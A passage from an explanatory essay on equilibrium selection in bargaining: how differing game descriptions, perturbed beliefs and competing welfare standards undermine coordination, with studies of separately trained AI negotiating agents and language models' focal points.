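The three utility functions describe the same person, so Nash's axiom of scale invariance rules out such differences. Harsanyi's procedure avoids them by multiplying the logarithms by an amount measured in the player's own utility. Dong and Zhang caution that their rule does not generally extend to logit errors. But Zhang found that in two-by-two games, six kinds of errors, including logit errors, give nearly the same dividing line between the two equilibria.

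As in the logit models of evolving conventions, the dependence on utility units makes sense only if the units measure how carefully a player chooses. The utility numbers would then contain information that a bargainer cannot learn from choices between lotteries and would have to learn some other way.

The path also depends on actions that nobody should choose. In one of Zhang's examples, both players have the same two actions. The first yields 5 if the other player matches it and 2 otherwise, while the second yields 4 if matched and 1 otherwise. The path leads to the first. Zhang then adds a third action that is dominated, meaning that it always yields less than the second. If the other player chooses it, the second action yields 7 and the first yields nothing. Against an opponent who chooses at random among all three, the second action yields 4 on average and the first only 2.3, and the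 path leads to the second. Zhang proves that in two-player symmetric games, adding one suitable dominated action can make the path lead to any strict equilibrium in which both players choose the same action.

This sensitivity may be an advantage for prediction. Zhang cites a 1990 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which dominated actions influenced which equilibrium people reached. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes another case where adding an outside option changes behaviour as the logit equilibrium predicts. But two players who want to use the path to coordinate must first list the same actions, including the useless ones.

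Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, where they used the path to rank language models. Common rankings average a model's results over all the prompts users submit, so a large number of similar prompts can distort them. Liu and colleagues instead set up a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt and earns more when it separates the models' answers, and the other two each choose a model to answer it. A model's rating depends on how well it would do against the other players' equilibrium choices, so the ranking needs a rule for choosing among equilibria.

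If a player has two actions, A and B, and someone adds two copies of B, random play gives A a probability of one quarter instead of one half. The path then starts from a different point and may end at a different equilibrium. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the measure of randomness that defines the path, so that identical actions share the probability of a single action. Their method also accounts for actions that are merely similar, which requires deciding how similar two prompts or models are.

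## When two bargainers model the same game differently

Two players who list different actions for the same game can follow the logit path to different equilibria. Other theories have the same problem, because someone has to describe the game before the theory can be used to select an equilibrium. Even players who both accept the Nash solution can make incompatible demands if they describe the game separately.

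In the 100-dollar example, the Nash solution depends on the exponent a of player 2's utility, which is 0.5 for a square root. The solution gives 100/(1 + a) dollars to player 1. In practice both sides would have to estimate a, perhaps from player 2's past choices. Even player 2 may not know it, since people do not experience their preferences as formulas.

Suppose player 1 uses the true value, 0.5, and demands 66.7 dollars, while player 2 uses 0.6 and demands 37.5. The demands add up to 104.2, so both get nothing. If we swap the estimates, they demand 62.5 and 33.3, which add up to 95.8, and 4.2 dollars go unclaimed. If both used 0.6, they would agree on 62.5 and 37.5 and waste nothing, so a mistake does less harm here when both players make it.

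The demands are incompatible whenever player 1's estimate is lower than player 2's. If their errors are independent and identically distributed, this happens half the time, however accurate the estimates are. Each player here treats his or her own estimate as the truth, whereas players in the earlier models of private information have a common prior and allow for such differences when choosing what to demand.

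The bargainers can protect themselves by asking for slightly less than the Nash solution recommends. In the table, each estimate is assumed to be right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so each demand has a standard deviation of about $2.20.

| Each player asks for less by (dollars) | Chance of agreement | Player 1's average dollars | Player 2's average dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33 | 16 |
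| 1 | 74% | 48 | 23 |
| 2 | 90% | 58 | 28 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 62 | 29 |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 59 | 25 |

With a margin of 4 dollars each, the players almost always agree but leave about 8 dollars unclaimed. Each gives up about 6 per cent of the utility they would get from the Nash solution to avoid a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing. If the estimates were twice as accurate, a margin of 2 dollars would be just as safe.

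The players also have to choose the margin, and each would like the other to bear more of it. If player 2 asks for $4 less, player 1 does best by asking for only about $2.50 less. A margin helps only if the players know roughly how far apart their descriptions of the game could be.

### Which parts of the description matter

Two players' descriptions of a game can differ in more than a numerical value. In each row of the table, both players accept the same theory but disagree about one feature of the 100-dollar example.

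| Feature | Shared theory | Player 1's description and claim | Player 2's description and claim | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point | Nash solution | She gets 10 dollars if they disagree: 70 | She gets nothing if they disagree: 33.3 | 103.3 |
| Available agreements | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | She may take any amount: 61.8 | She may take at most 80 dollars: 45.8 | 107.6 |
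| Order of moves | Alternating offers, discount factor 0.5 | She makes the first offer: 85.7 | He makes the first offer: 57.1 | 142.9 |
| Source of errors | Evolving contracts, errors only in one's own favour | All errors are equally likely: 66.7 | Costly errors are less likely: 90.5 | 157.2 |

The disagreement point affects the outcome under Zeuthen's rule, risk dominance and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as well as under the Nash solution. But in an alternating-offers game, an option to leave for 10 dollars would not change the outcome.

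The 80-dollar limit would not affect the Nash solution. Forward induction is more sensitive to how the players model the game. If only player 1 can burn money, in small enough steps, she gets 99 dollars when the players divide the money in single dollars, but 95 when they divide it in five-dollar notes.

The order of moves matters most in theories that examine each stage of a game, including forward induction. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the claims in the third row would exceed 100 dollars by only about 70 cents. The source of errors matters in evolutionary models, Nash's smoothing and global games.

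Duplicated strategies affect the 1988 theory and theories that begin with random play, such as level-k models and the logit path. In a unanimity game, suppose the players can name only division A (80 dollars for player 1 and 20 for player 2) or division B (40 and 60). A level-1 player 2 expects player 1 to choose at random, so he names B. But if player 2's description of the game lists A twice, once with payment in cash and once by bank transfer, he expects player 1 to name A two-thirds of the time. A then gives him an average utility of 2.98 and B only 2.58, so he names A.

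### Nearby beliefs can select any rationalizable choice

Including the players' uncertainty in the game, as global games do, does not free the theorist from these choices. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Weinstein and Yildiz showed that the result then depends on which uncertainty the theorist includes.

In their theorem, player 1 has beliefs about the payoffs (the first level), beliefs about player 2's beliefs about the payoffs (the second level), and so on without end. A choice is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of choices that are never a best reply. For any rationalizable choice and any level, there are beliefs that almost match the original ones up to that level but make this choice the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes in beliefs.

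To see how this works in the demand game with whole-dollar demands, suppose we want to select the 80–20 division:

1. Imagine a player 2 who believes, wrongly, that he will receive a huge bonus for demanding exactly 20 dollars. He demands 20 whatever he expects from player 1.
2. Imagine a player 1 who knows that there is no bonus but is sure that player 2 believes in it. Her only best reply is to demand 80.
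3. Now imagine a player 2 who knows that there is no bonus, and knows that player 1 knows this, but is sure that she thinks he believes in it. He expects her to demand 80, so he demands 20.
4. Each further step moves the false belief one level higher. After 50 steps, the players' beliefs match the ordinary description through 50 levels, yet 80–20 is still the only possibility.

The same construction works for 50–50 or 12–88. A demand of 90 is rationalizable for each player, so the construction can even select 90 for both, which always ends in disagreement.

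The construction assumes that, for every action, some possible payoffs make it best whatever the other player does. Weinstein and Yildiz call this the richness assumption. The same selections are possible when all the players' beliefs come from a common prior, so the theorem does not depend on players starting with incompatible views.

Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, which Weinstein and Yildiz use as an example, has such a prior. Two players each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each gets 0.4. A player who attacks alone loses 0.6, and one who does not attack gets nothing. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if a player is at least 60 per cent sure that the other will attack.

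Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that the payoff from a joint attack is −0.4 and that a lone attacker would lose 1.4. Only player 1 learns the true payoffs. If they are favourable, her computer sends player 2 a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

Player 2 does not attack if he receives no message, because the payoffs are then probably unfavourable. If player 1 receives no reply, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that her message never arrived, so she does not attack either. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Even players who have exchanged 20 messages do not attack, although both know the payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on through many levels.

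If we change the unfavourable payoff from −0.4 to 1.2, attacking alone yields 0.2, so player 1 attacks whenever she learns that the payoff is 1.2. By the same chain of reasoning, both players now attack after any number of messages. The first 20 levels of the players' beliefs are not enough to tell the two versions apart.

Weinstein and Yildiz call a prediction robust if it stays correct under every nearby description of the game when we apply the same selection theory throughout. They conclude that the only robust predictions a selection theory can make are ones that hold for every rationalizable choice. In the demand game, every positive whole-dollar demand below $100 is rationalizable, so a theory can make very few robust predictions.

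More encouragingly, their theorem also implies that players rarely have several rationalizable choices, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change in their beliefs can leave only one. If the set of possible payoffs is rich enough, common knowledge of rationality is usually enough to single out one outcome without Harsanyi and Selten's further criteria, but finding that outcome may require knowing the players' beliefs at every level.

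The problem persists in longer games. In a later paper, *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that in repeated games, nearby beliefs can select any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what he or she could secure alone.

### Are some perturbations more natural?

One defence of selection by perturbation is that many of the required beliefs are far-fetched. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed in 1997 that a small perturbation should leave the original payoffs very likely from the start. The e-mail game fails this test because it gives different payoffs a 50 per cent chance. The chance of favourable payoffs followed by 20 delivered messages is less than one in a million. According to Weinstein and Yildiz, under this stricter standard a nearby model can still select not attacking, the risk-dominant choice, but none can select attacking.

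Weinstein and Yildiz reply that this standard suits situations with a real earlier stage, in which the players receive information from a source whose probabilities they both know. Many situations have no such stage, and the prior is only a way to represent beliefs people already hold. Two bargainers who have estimated each other's preferences from different records may have no common prior for judging a perturbation.

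Stephen Morris later defended global games by stating directly what their players must believe. *Coordination and Incomplete Information* (Morris, 2019) defines a player's rank belief as the probability she assigns to being more optimistic about the payoffs than the other player. In a game where each player chooses whether to invest, both make the risk-dominant choice if it is common knowledge that each thinks this probability is one half. *Common belief foundations of global games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) argues that small private errors in global games produce an approximate version of this condition, which selects the equilibrium.

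This makes the defence easier to test, since an experimenter can ask people how they think their information compares with that of others. Morris does not regard the condition as a general method of selection, and he notes that it is less plausible when public information is strong. He also suggests that players could behave as the theory predicts if they naively assume that every pattern of choices by the others is equally likely. But the comparison of A and B showed that in bargaining, two players who each treat the other's choice as a coin toss can insist on different divisions.

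Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, questions the richness assumption, which allows doubt about every feature of the payoffs. He considers this an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. For example, bargainers may reasonably take it for granted that nobody receives a bonus for demanding exactly 20 dollars. If this is common knowledge, the argument for 80–20 cannot start from such a bonus, and all the divisions in the demand game remain possible. Ruling out implausible payoffs therefore does not by itself select an equilibrium.

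### Agreeing on a model first

The players could agree on a description of the game before they bargain, instead of asking which one is most natural. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes this for AI systems and for people who negotiate with the help of AI. Each party reports its private model, the parties combine the reports by a method both accept, and they apply an agreed solution to the combined model. A party that finds the other's report unacceptable can refuse and return to its original strategy.

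Both players have a reason to misreport. In the 100-dollar example, player 1 gains if they agree on a lower exponent for player 2's utility, and player 2 gains if they agree on a higher one. If each could report any number from 0 to 1 and they averaged the two, she would report 0 and he would report 1. They would always agree on 0.5, whatever his true exponent, and so would learn nothing about his preferences.

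The incentive is just as strong if each player reports only his or her own utility function. Kıbrıs cites a 1979 result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian that players under the Nash solution always do best by claiming to be as tolerant of risk as the rules allow. If player 2 claims to be risk-neutral, he gets 50 dollars instead of 33.3. Bargaining does not break down, because both players use the false report, but the division no longer reflects his dislike of risk.

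Clifton's solution is to refuse when the reports are too far apart, since a large difference is evidence of lying. Suppose the players average their reports only if the reports differ by at most 0.2, and their estimates have the same errors as before. If both are honest, they refuse only about once in 200 negotiations. This is about as safe as the margin of 4 dollars each, but leaves no money unclaimed. If each distorts the exponent by 0.05 in their own favour, the distortions cancel out when averaged, but the rate of refusal rises to about 8 per cent. A stricter limit of 0.1 would discourage smaller lies but also reject about 16 per cent of honest pairs.

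Clifton simulated a similar problem in a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to hold firm while the other gives way, and both do badly if both hold firm. Each agent saw the payoffs with a random error and by default played its part in the equilibrium that seemed to have the highest total payoff. Both agents held firm a quarter of the time. He then let the agents exchange reports, and treated the designers' choice of how much their agents should distort their reports as another game. He concludes that even in equilibrium the agents will sometimes fail to agree on a model, because they must sometimes refuse to agree to discourage lying.

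Lying would matter less if the players could check each other's reports. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study computer agents that can inspect each other and disclose private information conditionally. This could help with private facts, such as an agent's own preferences, but agents whose honest estimates differ would still need a rule for combining them.

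A shared model can also cause conflict if it is wrong. For example, Clifton notes that parties who underestimate the risk of a false alarm about a nuclear attack may agree to keep their weapons on sensitive triggers, because their common model implies that nobody will launch. He also acknowledges that his proposal does not remove the selection problem, because the designers need compatible ways of combining models and choosing a solution. He leaves open how much the method would help if they do not coordinate.

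## Could independently designed AI agents share one selection theory?

Clifton's method requires the parties to exchange reports before they bargain. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider a harder case, in which two companies train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without any explicit coordination. Their agents could still reach an agreement if they used the same theory of equilibrium selection. The argument that they would do so has five premises:

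1. Some theory selects exactly one outcome in every game.
2. The agents can compute that outcome.
3. Both agents describe the game in the same way.
4. Each agent knows that the other uses the theory.
5. No designer gains by choosing a different theory.

Stastny and colleagues use a small game that is convenient for testing these premises.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
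| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is a strict equilibrium for both players to choose B, and also for both to choose S. Player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S, but both would rather match than not.

### A unique answer that agents can compute

The Harsanyi–Selten theory is meant to satisfy the first premise, but it gives a bad answer in this game. The product of the deviation losses is 4 × 1 at B and 2 × 2 at S, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Doubling player 2's utilities makes the players' positions mirror images, so the theory selects the mixed equilibrium, as in the earlier choice between 80–20 and 20–80. Player 1 chooses B two-thirds of the time and player 2 chooses it one-third of the time. Two agents that shared this theory perfectly would therefore fail to match in 56 per cent of cases. Player 1 would expect a payoff of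 1.33 and player 2 a payoff of 0.67, but each would get more from the strict equilibrium they like less, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 at S and player 2 a payoff of 1 at B.

The answer is easy to compute in a game this small, but the tracing procedure can be intractable in large games. Liu and colleagues point out that both selection and computation are much easier in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable, so it does not matter if the players have different equilibria in mind. Bargaining games lack this property because both players can lose.

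Looking for a coarse correlated equilibrium can make computation easier. This is a plan in which a shared random device recommends a choice to each player, and neither could do better on average by ignoring the recommendation and committing to one choice in advance. Any average of two such plans is another such plan, so exactly one is the most random, as measured by entropy. Liu and colleagues use a refined version of this idea to rate language models, not to play games. In the game above, the most random plan produces a mismatch 41 per cent of the time and gives the players average payoffs of 1.78 and 0.89.

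The same device could instead toss a fair coin to decide whether both players choose B or both choose S. They would never mismatch, and their expected payoffs would be 3 and 1.5. This is the Nash solution when lotteries are available, since the product of the payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 at either strict equilibrium. It is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because each player gets 75 per cent of their best payoff. So in this game a rule can give a single answer, be easy to compute and never waste any payoff, provided that both agents can see the same coin.

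### Different labels for the same game

The previous section showed that a small difference between two estimates of player 2's utility can make the players' demands incompatible. Agents can also fail to coordinate even when they know the payoffs exactly, because the payoffs don't determine how each agent should label the options.

Researchers study this problem as zero-shot coordination, in which agents from separate training runs must cooperate the first time they meet. In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself and can settle on an arbitrary convention. Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play will settle on one of the nine better levers, but two agents from separate runs will choose the same one only one time in nine.

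In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play. The agent's partner sees the interchangeable options under shuffled labels, so a habit of pulling one particular lever is no longer useful. The nine better levers now yield only 0.11 on average, so agents learn to pull the tenth, the only one they can identify without a label, and earn 0.9.

Other-play makes agents respect the symmetries of a game, much as Harsanyi and Selten's theory does. But Johannes Treutlein and colleagues found that it can leave several equally good policies that do not work together. Suppose two agents are paid only if they pull the same lever, and there are three levers, two that pay 1 and one that pays 0.5. If both agents choose at random between the two better levers, they match half the time and earn 0.5 on average. If both always pull the third lever, they also earn 0.5. But if one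 agent learns the first policy and the other learns the second, they never match. To avoid this, both designers need the same rule for breaking ties.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about focal points. If the players rank a game's equilibria by the same measure of salience, a small random adjustment to the salience scores will break any ties. But both players must use the same adjustment, which is already a form of coordination. If they rank the equilibria differently, there may be no common focal point. They can still coordinate in special cases, such as when both recognise the same equilibrium as the only one without a symmetrical counterpart.

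Even researchers can use one name for different games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) lists an 11–20 money request game with different rules from Arad and Rubinstein's. The player with the lower request gets that amount and the other gets nothing, unless the requests add up to 20 or less, which is impossible because each player must request at least 11. Affonso gives the equilibrium as 15 each, but if tied players split the amount, a player could do better by requesting 14. The only equilibrium is then 11 each, well below what most people requested in Arad and Rubinstein's game.

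### Designers who prefer different theories

Suppose the agents describe the game identically and both companies publish the theory their agents use. If that theory selects a strict equilibrium, the theory is self-enforcing, because neither designer can gain by departing from it alone. But this is true of every theory that selects a strict equilibrium, so it is no reason to adopt one over another.

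The choice of theory matters to the designers because different theories benefit different sides. Stastny and colleagues describe the competing standards as welfare functions, which combine both players' payoffs into a single score. In the small game, a utilitarian function adds the payoffs and selects B, where the total is 5 instead of 4. An egalitarian function uses the worse-off player's payoff and selects S, where it is 2 instead of 1. If each designer must choose one of these two standards, they get 4 and 1 when both choose the utilitarian standard, 2 and 2 when both choose the egalitarian one, and nothing when they choose differently. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the designers face the same selection problem when they choose a standard.

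If the designers choose without knowing each other's choice, they are likely to choose different standards. Designer 1 does best with the utilitarian standard if she thinks there is at least a one-third chance that designer 2 has chosen it too. The same threshold applies to designer 2 and the egalitarian standard. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either standard, each chooses the one that favours their own side, and their agents never agree.

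Someone who accepts Nash's axiom of scale invariance could reject both standards, because tripling player 2's utilities, which leaves his preferences unchanged, switches the utilitarian standard to S and the egalitarian one to B. That leaves fewer candidates, but Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both satisfy the axiom and give different answers in the 100-dollar example. The choice matters a lot to both designers, since the methods compared earlier gave player 1 between 9.5 and 66.7 dollars.

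The designers could use risk dominance to choose between theories. In Kamijo's version of the demand game, it favours the Nash solution over equal division. But designer 2 can work out in advance that this would cost him 16.7 dollars, so he has a reason to reject risk dominance as the test.

The conflict is weaker if designers do not know which side their agents will represent. Suppose a company expects its agents to play each role in the small game equally often and values a unit of payoff the same in both. It would expect an average of 2.5 under the utilitarian standard, 2.25 with a fair coin toss and 2 under the egalitarian standard, so every company in this position would prefer the utilitarian standard. Developers of general-purpose agents, whose customers include both buyers and sellers, may be close to this position, but a company that builds agents only for landlords is not.

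Customers can also change how a general-purpose agent behaves by giving it instructions. With the instructions on strategic reasoning described earlier, Manning and Horton's agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without them. Two customers who use the same model may therefore have agents that play differently, and each has an incentive to write instructions that favour their own side.

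### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents meet, using two learning methods. In the first, LOLA, each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns to maximise a chosen welfare function together with its partner, and to punish a partner that stops cooperating.

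They compared cross-play in two kinds of games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game have one obvious way to cooperate, and agents from different training runs usually did so. The repeated version of the small game above and a more complicated coin game have several ways to cooperate. In these two games, agents with the same welfare function did only slightly worse in cross-play than agents trained together, but agents with different welfare functions did much worse.

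Agents that used the same learning method did not always arrive at a common standard. LOLA does not specify a welfare function, and in the repeated small game, separate runs settled on different equilibria. Agents cooperated well with the partners they had trained with but often failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

In the more complicated coin game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid. They can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The players earn the most in total if they always collect the cooperation coin. If they instead maximise a welfare function that penalises inequality, the less favoured player sometimes takes a disagreement coin.

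The table shows cross-play scores for the tit-for-tat agents in this game. A score of 1 means the agents did as well as possible by at least one welfare function, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: averse to inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent: averse to inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
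| First agent: accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards led to failure in only one of the two possible arrangements. In that arrangement, where the score was 0.12, each agent probably followed the standard that favoured its own side, so each demanded more than the other would allow. With the standards swapped, each agent would probably have accepted less than the other was willing to give. If so, disagreement about standards does the most harm when designers choose the standards that benefit them.

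The agents that accept either standard start with one. If the other agent seems to be following a different acceptable standard, they choose again at random. They punish only behaviour that fits neither. In the repeated small game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no common standard.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts both standards will follow the inequality-averse one if its opponent accepts nothing else. A designer who expects the other agent to adapt therefore gains by making their own inflexible, and if both designers do this, the original conflict returns.

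The results may overstate how well a shared standard works. For the small game, Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which utilitarian training led to the egalitarian outcome. They also gave the agents full knowledge of each other's rewards, so none of the failures came from misjudging those rewards. The agents were small networks that learned only from playing these games. Language models also learn from large amounts of human writing, which might give them shared conventions before they meet.

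### Focal points in language models

Aharon and colleagues tested this possibility with more than 20 models. They used 28 questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players had to choose the same option from a short list. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

The researchers divided how often two randomly chosen answers matched by how often they would match under random choice. Random choice therefore scores 1, and with five options a perfect match scores 5. On the Nottingham questions, people who were trying to coordinate scored 2.18. Meta's Llama models scored 2.50 with each other, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 2.14. When the researchers mixed answers from several model families, people did clearly better than the models on these questions. So models from different families share some focal points,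 but models from the same family share more.

The models' choices also depended on how the researchers worded the task. The table shows two questions on which people coordinated well.

| Options | People's usual choice | Models without a hint | Models told to choose the option most unlike the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first | Ontario |
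| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Chocolate | Nothing |

On the question about prizes, two people trying to coordinate would match about 87 per cent of the time, while two of the models' answers would match only 54 per cent. A hint could help the models match each other without helping them match people. With the hint in the last column, models asked just to pick one of the five places matched 99 per cent of the time, almost always on Ontario. They matched only 57 per cent of the time when asked to coordinate. If one designer included this hint and another did not, their agents could easily choose different options.

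More reasoning did not solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often produced a long explanation and then chose the first option on the list, as other models did. Some models justified this by saying that another language model would probably do the same. But the researchers had shuffled the options, so two agents that both chose the first one could still fail to match. On a question about years, models often chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people mostly chose 2000. When told to think about Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B with high reasoning often chose 1978, the year the local football team won the league.

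None of these questions involves a conflict of interest. Aharon and colleagues also tested models in a game closer to bargaining. Two players see discs of different values on a board, and each decides who should get each disc. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value. The researchers matched the models' choices with decisions that students made in an earlier experiment.

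Pairs of students together earned 51 points across the games. When a GPT-oss model replaced one of them, the total rose to about 61. If both players had claimed every disc, they would have lost 42 points between them. GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearest player. This suggests it used the same focal principle that helped people in Isoni and colleagues' experiment with objects and bases.

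The wording of the model's instructions mattered less for the larger model in this game. With the smaller GPT-oss-20B as the opponent, the students' average score ranged from 9.6 to 26.4 depending on the instructions. With GPT-oss-120B, it ranged only from 30.2 to 33.3. But no two models played each other in these comparisons, and the students could not react to what the models did. A shared tendency to cooperate with people does not show which of two models would yield if they competed for the same disc.

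### Models from different developers

Earlier work gave reason to doubt that language models would solve such conflicts on their own. Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas but poorly in a repeated battle of the sexes, where it failed to take turns with its partner. It coordinated better when they asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

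In 2026, Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The games included van Damme's stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7 for one joint choice and 7 and 10 for the other. In most of the games, the players played ten rounds and could see all earlier moves. In the six games in the coordination category, every model's choices matched its opponent's between 62 and 85 per cent of the time, which Affonso describes as convergence.

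This is weak evidence of a common selection theory. Two models can each match their opponents 75 per cent of the time without favouring the same equilibrium. The category also includes matching pennies, in which one player tries not to match. Players who can see the history may learn to coordinate over several rounds, whereas a shared theory should work in the first round.

Only 16 of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other. The nine stronger models faced opponents that followed fixed strategies, with one trial per combination of game and opponent. The reported trial counts are also inconsistent, with 54,560 for one of the study's two parts but only 51,906 for the whole study.

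The results from the Nash demand game are more directly relevant. Players in identical positions divided 100 tokens, so the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and equal division all give 50 tokens each. In cross-play, the models' average demands ranged from about 32 to 51 per cent. If a model that demanded 32 tokens met one that demanded 51, they would leave 17 unclaimed, while two models demanding 51 would get nothing. The averages may combine very different demands, but they do not suggest that the models all followed one theory, even though the main theories agree here.

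A convention among current models might also disappear when developers update them. Affonso found large changes between generations in how often models cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games:

| Developer | Older model | Cooperation | Newer model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

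These games mostly test willingness to cooperate, not equilibrium selection, and the two OpenAI models may differ in size as well as age. But the changes show why an agent's behaviour last year may not be enough to predict its successor's. Affonso randomised the labels and order of the options, which should reduce the effect of arbitrary wording, but did not test different cover stories or goals at scale. Evidence from Aharon and colleagues suggests that changing the cover story or goal could matter.

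### Limiting the losses when selection fails

Designers who cannot guarantee a common theory can still try to make failure less harmful. Stastny and colleagues show that when two agents play their parts in different equilibria, neither can get more than the lower of its payoffs in those equilibria. If player 1 could get more, she would already have a reason to deviate from one of them. In the repeated small game, player 1 therefore gets at most 2 per round and player 2 at most 1.

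The agents can do much worse if they treat each other's behaviour as cheating. Player 1 punishes player 2 most harshly by continuing to choose B, and player 2 punishes player 1 most harshly by continuing to choose S. If both do this, they get nothing for the rest of the game, although each is enforcing an equilibrium that the other could have accepted.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to reduce such losses. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions people give their agents so that everyone does at least as well as before, however the agents choose among equilibria. Suppose two companies' agents are dividing 100 dollars, and failure to agree leads to a lawsuit that costs each company 30 dollars. The companies could tell their agents to bargain exactly as if a lawsuit would follow failure, but to walk away if they fail to agree. The agreements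 stay the same, and a failure costs each company nothing instead of 30 dollars. The companies do not need to know how likely failure is or which division the agents would choose.

The agents must behave as though failure were still expensive. If player 1's agent becomes bolder because the threat of a lawsuit is gone, the agreements can change and player 2 may end up worse off. Each company also needs a way to check the other's instructions, since a company that gives up its threat to sue could weaken its position if the other keeps its own.

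In 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé extended the idea to players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. The programs first work out what would happen by default. If the result is inefficient, they can renegotiate to an outcome that is better for both players. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate at least until that player gets their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. Players who choose such programs are therefore guaranteed at least these payoffs.

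In the small game, the guarantee is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, the same amounts that limited what agents with different equilibria could get. The programs could achieve it with a lottery that gives equal chances to both choosing B, both choosing S and a mismatch. The lottery keeps a one-third chance of getting nothing because the players would have to agree on how to share any further gain, which brings back the selection problem.

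The guarantee doesn't help in the original 100-dollar example, because some efficient divisions give a player nothing, so the lowest efficient payoff is no better than disagreement. The method helps most when conflict would leave the players worse off than even a very unfavourable agreement, as in the lawsuit.

It also depends on how each player expects the other to respond to a willingness to renegotiate. If player 1's willingness leads player 2 to make a more aggressive initial demand, player 1 could lose more from the harder bargaining than she gains from the safer fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumptions rule out this response. Designers who want the guarantee must therefore be confident that the other program will not exploit their willingness to renegotiate, and reading its code would help them check.
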